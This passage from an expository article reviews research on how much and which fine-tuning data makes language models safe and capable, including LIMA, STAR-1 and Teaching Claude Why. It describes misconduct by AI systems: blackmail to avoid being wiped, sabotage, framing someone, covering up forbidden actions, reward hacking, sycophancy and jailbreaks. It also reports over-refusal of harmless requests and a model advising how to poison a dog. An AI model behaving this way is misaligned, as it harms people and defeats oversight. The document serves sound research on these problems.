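| Hardest half | about 20% | 8.5% |
| Easiest half | about 0.3% | 0.7% |

A learner with the full pool simply copies the generator's boundary, mistakes included. The easiest half removes nearly all of the error. (The hardest half does slightly better than the full pool despite its worse labels, because the selector's choice itself reveals where the true boundary runs.)

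Dohmatob and colleagues link the result about weak generators to the principle that "more is more", but the theorem doesn't support that reading. Both rules discard equally many examples, and in this case discarding half beats keeping everything.

### The one case in four

Their simulations address the question of how much to keep. They compare the "keep hard" rule with random selection at every fraction, for small and large pools and for strong and weak generators. The lowest error came from these choices:

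| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Small pool | Keep everything | Keep everything |
| Large pool | Keep a small, hard subset | Keep everything |

When the pool is small, removing even the less useful examples hurts the learner. Only a large pool with good labels leaves enough examples after heavy selection. The advantage of selection can't last indefinitely as the pool grows, because with perfect labels and unlimited data, a learner trained on the full pool makes no mistakes either.

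The result in the lower right box depends on the selector. In that simulation, the selector was no better than the generator and kept hard examples, which are the wrong kind for a weak generator. A good selector that kept easy examples could have reversed the result, as the 10% example shows.

Dohmatob and colleagues also make an error in describing the case where the small subset wins. They say they set the selector's quality equal to the generator's, and the cosine between the two at 0.5. This is impossible for a perfect generator, since both vectors would equal the true one and their cosine would be 1. The error is probably a misprint, because the simulations matched the theory, but it leaves unclear how good a selector the small subset needed.

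### How far the theory reaches

The theorem concerns a linear classifier, so Dohmatob and colleagues also ran tests on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained an image model on some or all of the collection, used it to label images and choose which to keep, and trained a new model on the result. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first model was trained on 160,000 images, while keeping hard ones worked better when it was trained on all 1.2 million. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the difference did not come from longer training.

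In a further test, a model was retrained on its own labels over several rounds. Its accuracy fell when it trained on all the data and held steady when it trained only on hard, valid examples. These experiments show that the switch from easy to hard examples also occurs outside linear models. But the same model labelled and selected the examples, so its quality in both roles rose together, whereas the theory treats them as separate.

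Dohmatob and colleagues reinterpret published language-model scores and ran no language-model experiments of their own. They compare the AIME averages from LIMO and s1, where less data looked better, with the hard-question scores from Sun and colleagues, where more data was better. (They give the million-example score as 64.9%, but the original table has 64.6%.) They explain the difference by proposing that the base model is a strong generator for most AIME questions and a weak one for the hard ones.

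More data may not lower the average score. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the average over all 30 questions rose from 55.7% with 1,000 examples to 71.7% with a million. More data looked worse on average only in scores that other teams had measured, including the weak run on OpenThoughts-114k.

The explanation also wrongly treats the base model as the generator. In the theory, the generator labels the training data, but the base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did not write the solutions in these datasets. Stronger models such as R1 did, as Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. R1 solves 78% of the hard questions, and Sun and colleagues had removed its wrong answers from their training data. R1 is therefore a strong generator for hard questions too, so the theory implies that, with a large pool, a small subset of hard examples would work best.

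Nobody knows in advance how many examples make a pool large for a given task, so the theory could fit either outcome. A defender could argue that 20,000 examples are still a small pool for questions this hard, in which case the right choice under the theory is also to keep everything. That explanation fits the scores reasonably well.

The learner in the theory also has no pretraining and must find the boundary from the examples alone. LIMO's results depended on what the model had learned in pretraining, since the same 817 examples gave 57.1% with one Qwen model and 10.0% with an older one. Both runs used the same generator, selector and pool, so the theory can't explain the difference.

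## How much data safe behaviour needs

A dataset that makes a model helpful on average may be too small, or too uniform, to make it safe. A model that gains ten correct answers on a mathematics test and loses one has improved, but on a safety test the one bad answer can matter more than the ten good ones. Refusing other requests does not undo the harm from a single set of working instructions for a poison. People who want such instructions can also keep asking. If a model refuses a harmful request 96% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 17 times has an even chance of getting an answer.

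### LIMA's thirteen safety examples

LIMA's 1,000 training examples include 13 full or partial refusals. Zhou and colleagues checked the trained model's answers to 30 sensitive test prompts and judged 24 of them (80%) safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and the model answered only six of those safely.

LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the harmful intent was implicit. In one prompt, a user with a noisy neighbour asked what to put in the neighbour's dog's food that "will look natural". LIMA recommended an allergy medicine and explained how to give it.

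With six safe answers out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Zhou and colleagues also don't report results for a model trained without the 13 examples, so the refusals might have come partly from pretraining or from the polite tone of the other 987. They acknowledge that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a weak response.

### A few hundred refusals

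In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on 20,000 general examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, plus varying numbers of safety examples, from 100 to 2,000. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe response, usually a refusal. The requests came from a public collection of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave, and an OpenAI model wrote the responses.

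When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large drop. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

After training with 2,000 safety examples, the model was needlessly cautious in more than half of its answers to 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about where to "shoot" a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests with alarming wording. If so, adding more refusals would make the problem worse.

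The form of the safety examples also mattered. When they were all questions, such as how to break into a house, the models complied more often with harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one, than when the examples were instructions or an equal mix of both. Refusals therefore carried over only partly from questions to instructions.

The main harmfulness score came from a small model that tended to rate helpful answers as harmful, so it could not penalise needless refusals. A second version of the scoring model, trained on helpful examples as well, showed the same overall pattern. Bianchi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, more than 2,000 safety examples, or whether larger models need more safety examples. They kept the general data at 20,000 examples, so the number of safety examples and their share of the mixture rose together. A developer with a million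 general examples therefore can't tell whether to add 600 safety examples or keep the same proportion and add 30,000.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, applied the approach of LIMO and s1 to the safety of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek's R1 answered each request with a safety policy for that type of request in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 by dropping examples from over-represented sources and categories.

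They ran SFT on five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The safety score is the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks with 1,033 prompts in all, and the reasoning score is the average over five benchmarks:

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
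| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

These are large gains for 1,000 examples, but the averages don't show where the remaining failures are. The 32B model answered all 313 prompts of one benchmark safely but failed on 16 of 250 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

To find out what made the data work, Wang and colleagues compared it with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset of 40,000 examples with reasoning. These are the safety scores:

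| Training data | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 45.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with middling scores | 76.0 | 83.9 |
| STAR-1 pool, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3 | 93.3 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for selection, since both sets are the same size and came from the same pool. The comparison with SafeChain is weaker because the two datasets contain different requests as well as different reasoning. The main experiments leave out the two controls that would settle the "less is more" question: 1,000 random examples from the STAR-1 pool, and the whole pool of about 41,000. Middling examples are a poor substitute for random ones, because a selection rule can look good just by avoiding the middling ones.

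Whether the example responses should include reasoning depended on the model. Removing the reasoning lowered the 1.5B reasoning model's safety score from 90.3 to 54.1. Ordinary chat models scored higher without it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 91.4 with the reasoning and 97.7 without it. This fits the GRAPE result that the most useful response is one the model might have written itself.

The trained models also refused some harmless requests. To reduce these refusals, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the 1,000 harmful requests. They added 915 of these variants, nearly as many examples as the safety training itself used, with new answers from R1. Two models then answered 78.1% of borderline harmless requests, up from 68.9%, but the safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3.

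### Training on the test and training on reasons

Refusing a harmful request is a fairly simple behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a harder one in Anthropic's Claude models. Their tests give Claude, acting as an agent, a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one scenario, Claude learns from company emails that an official plans to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

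The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of invented scenarios much like the tests, keeping only transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. They then generated responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction, for example to weigh ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training the model on the more thoughtful responses. In a third dataset, users instead asked for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced.

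| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 examples of the right action did little to make behaviour safer, but examples that also gave reasons helped much more. The advice data worked as well as the largest test-like dataset with about 1/28 of the text, though it still had four times as much text as LIMA.

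Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on this audit, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on scenarios like those in the test is therefore risky, because the test can no longer reveal the misalignment, much of which remains.

The advice data worked partly because its answers had been rewritten. Claude wrote a first answer to each dilemma, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for a dataset that resembles the test and has answers rewritten in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement on the audit came from the new kind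 of situation and how much from better answers.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. Adding unused tools and more varied instructions to the reinforcement learning prompts gave a small further improvement, even though the users' requests stayed the same. The effect of a fine-tuning set also depends partly on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications.

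Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is a judgment from experience, not the result of an experiment that varied the training data, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the advice result. Anthropic has used these training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the Claude models in the recent incidents were probably trained this way.

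Training against safety benchmarks can sometimes improve a model's behaviour outside those benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods and data that improved several safety benchmarks at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. Using several benchmarks may have made narrow fixes less likely to succeed.

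### Training on a model's own answers

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write much of its own training data, then filtered or rewrote it. Rejection fine-tuning also relies on a model's own answers, and any bad habits in those answers may end up in the training set.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this by deliberately giving open models one of four faults:

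- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad advice, here about money.
- **Spurious correlation:** relying on a coincidence in the data, here that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" were positive.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

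About 20 training examples were enough to make the models sycophantic, even though in every example the user's answer was correct and the model was right to confirm it. After training, the models agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average, excluding runs in which sycophancy did not appear.

Each faulty model then answered new prompts and trained on its own answers. In the control condition, it wrote one answer per prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and trained on all of them. The other conditions selected answers in various ways. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points:

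| Fault | No selection | Most probable of three | Best of three, by a reranking model | Only answers that agree across formats | Best of several, by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −2.8 | −27.7 | −2.0 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | +2.2 | −3.9 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 | −1.7 | +4.2 | +1.5 |

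Training on unselected answers reduced reward hacking and slightly reduced emergent misalignment, so neither improvement required selection. Sycophancy barely changed without selection but rose under three of the four selection rules shown. Under ordinary rejection fine-tuning (the last column), sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only slightly on average.

Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, picking the highest-scoring one makes the fault more common, and picking from more candidates increases it further. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the scorer always rates them above honest ones. The highest-scoring of three answers is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate rises to $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. If the scorer always rates honest answers higher, the rate falls to $0.4^3$, or 6%.

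In practice, the scores they examined had little relation to the faults, including sycophancy, so selection should have had little effect according to their own theorem. They conclude that the improvements come mostly from training on self-generated text, but that selection drives the rise in sycophancy. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the weak relation between scores and faults. Sycophancy also rose by 6.0 points with a method that involves no selection, which wrote one answer per prompt and added the model's own score to it.

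The rise in sycophancy could come from random sampling, because the unselected answers used the most probable token at each step, while several of the other methods sampled with some randomness. As evidence against this, Africa and Mani point to a method in which the model revises its own draft. The draft has no randomness, and sycophancy still rose by 7.8 points. But the model trained on the revision, which did involve random sampling.

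The filter that keeps answers only if they agree across formats is a better control, since its answers were also generated without randomness. In matched runs, training with this filter raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than training without selection. This is weak evidence, because the p-value was 0.042 and this was the only one of several comparisons to fall below 0.05. The filter also left fewer examples to train on.

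The results varied with the model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points across the methods in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B but did not rise in the Instruct version. Reward hacking increased in all ten runs on two 70B models, although it had mostly fallen in smaller models. Each 70B run used only one random seed, and all the faults were artificial, so the experiments show that self-generated data can strengthen a fault but not how often this happens in ordinary development.

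### Counting failures

Whether more safety data seems to help depends partly on whether one counts good behaviour or failures. When Kutasov and colleagues increased their data from 30 to 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios with reasoning, good behaviour rose only from about 97% to 99%. That gain would look like a plateau on a test of helpfulness, but it removed about two thirds of the failures. Adding data of the same kind does not reliably help, however, since increasing SafeChain from 1,000 to 40,000 examples removed only about a tenth of the 7B model's failures.

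The evidence on the variety of safety examples is weaker. For the same number of examples, a mix of questions and instructions did better than questions alone but not clearly better than instructions alone. This may only mean that the training data should include the kind of request used in the test.

None of the public safety benchmarks in the STAR-1 experiments has more than 370 prompts. A model that answers all 313 prompts of one benchmark safely could still fail on about 1% of similar requests, so these results can't show how much training data it takes to make failures rarer than that.
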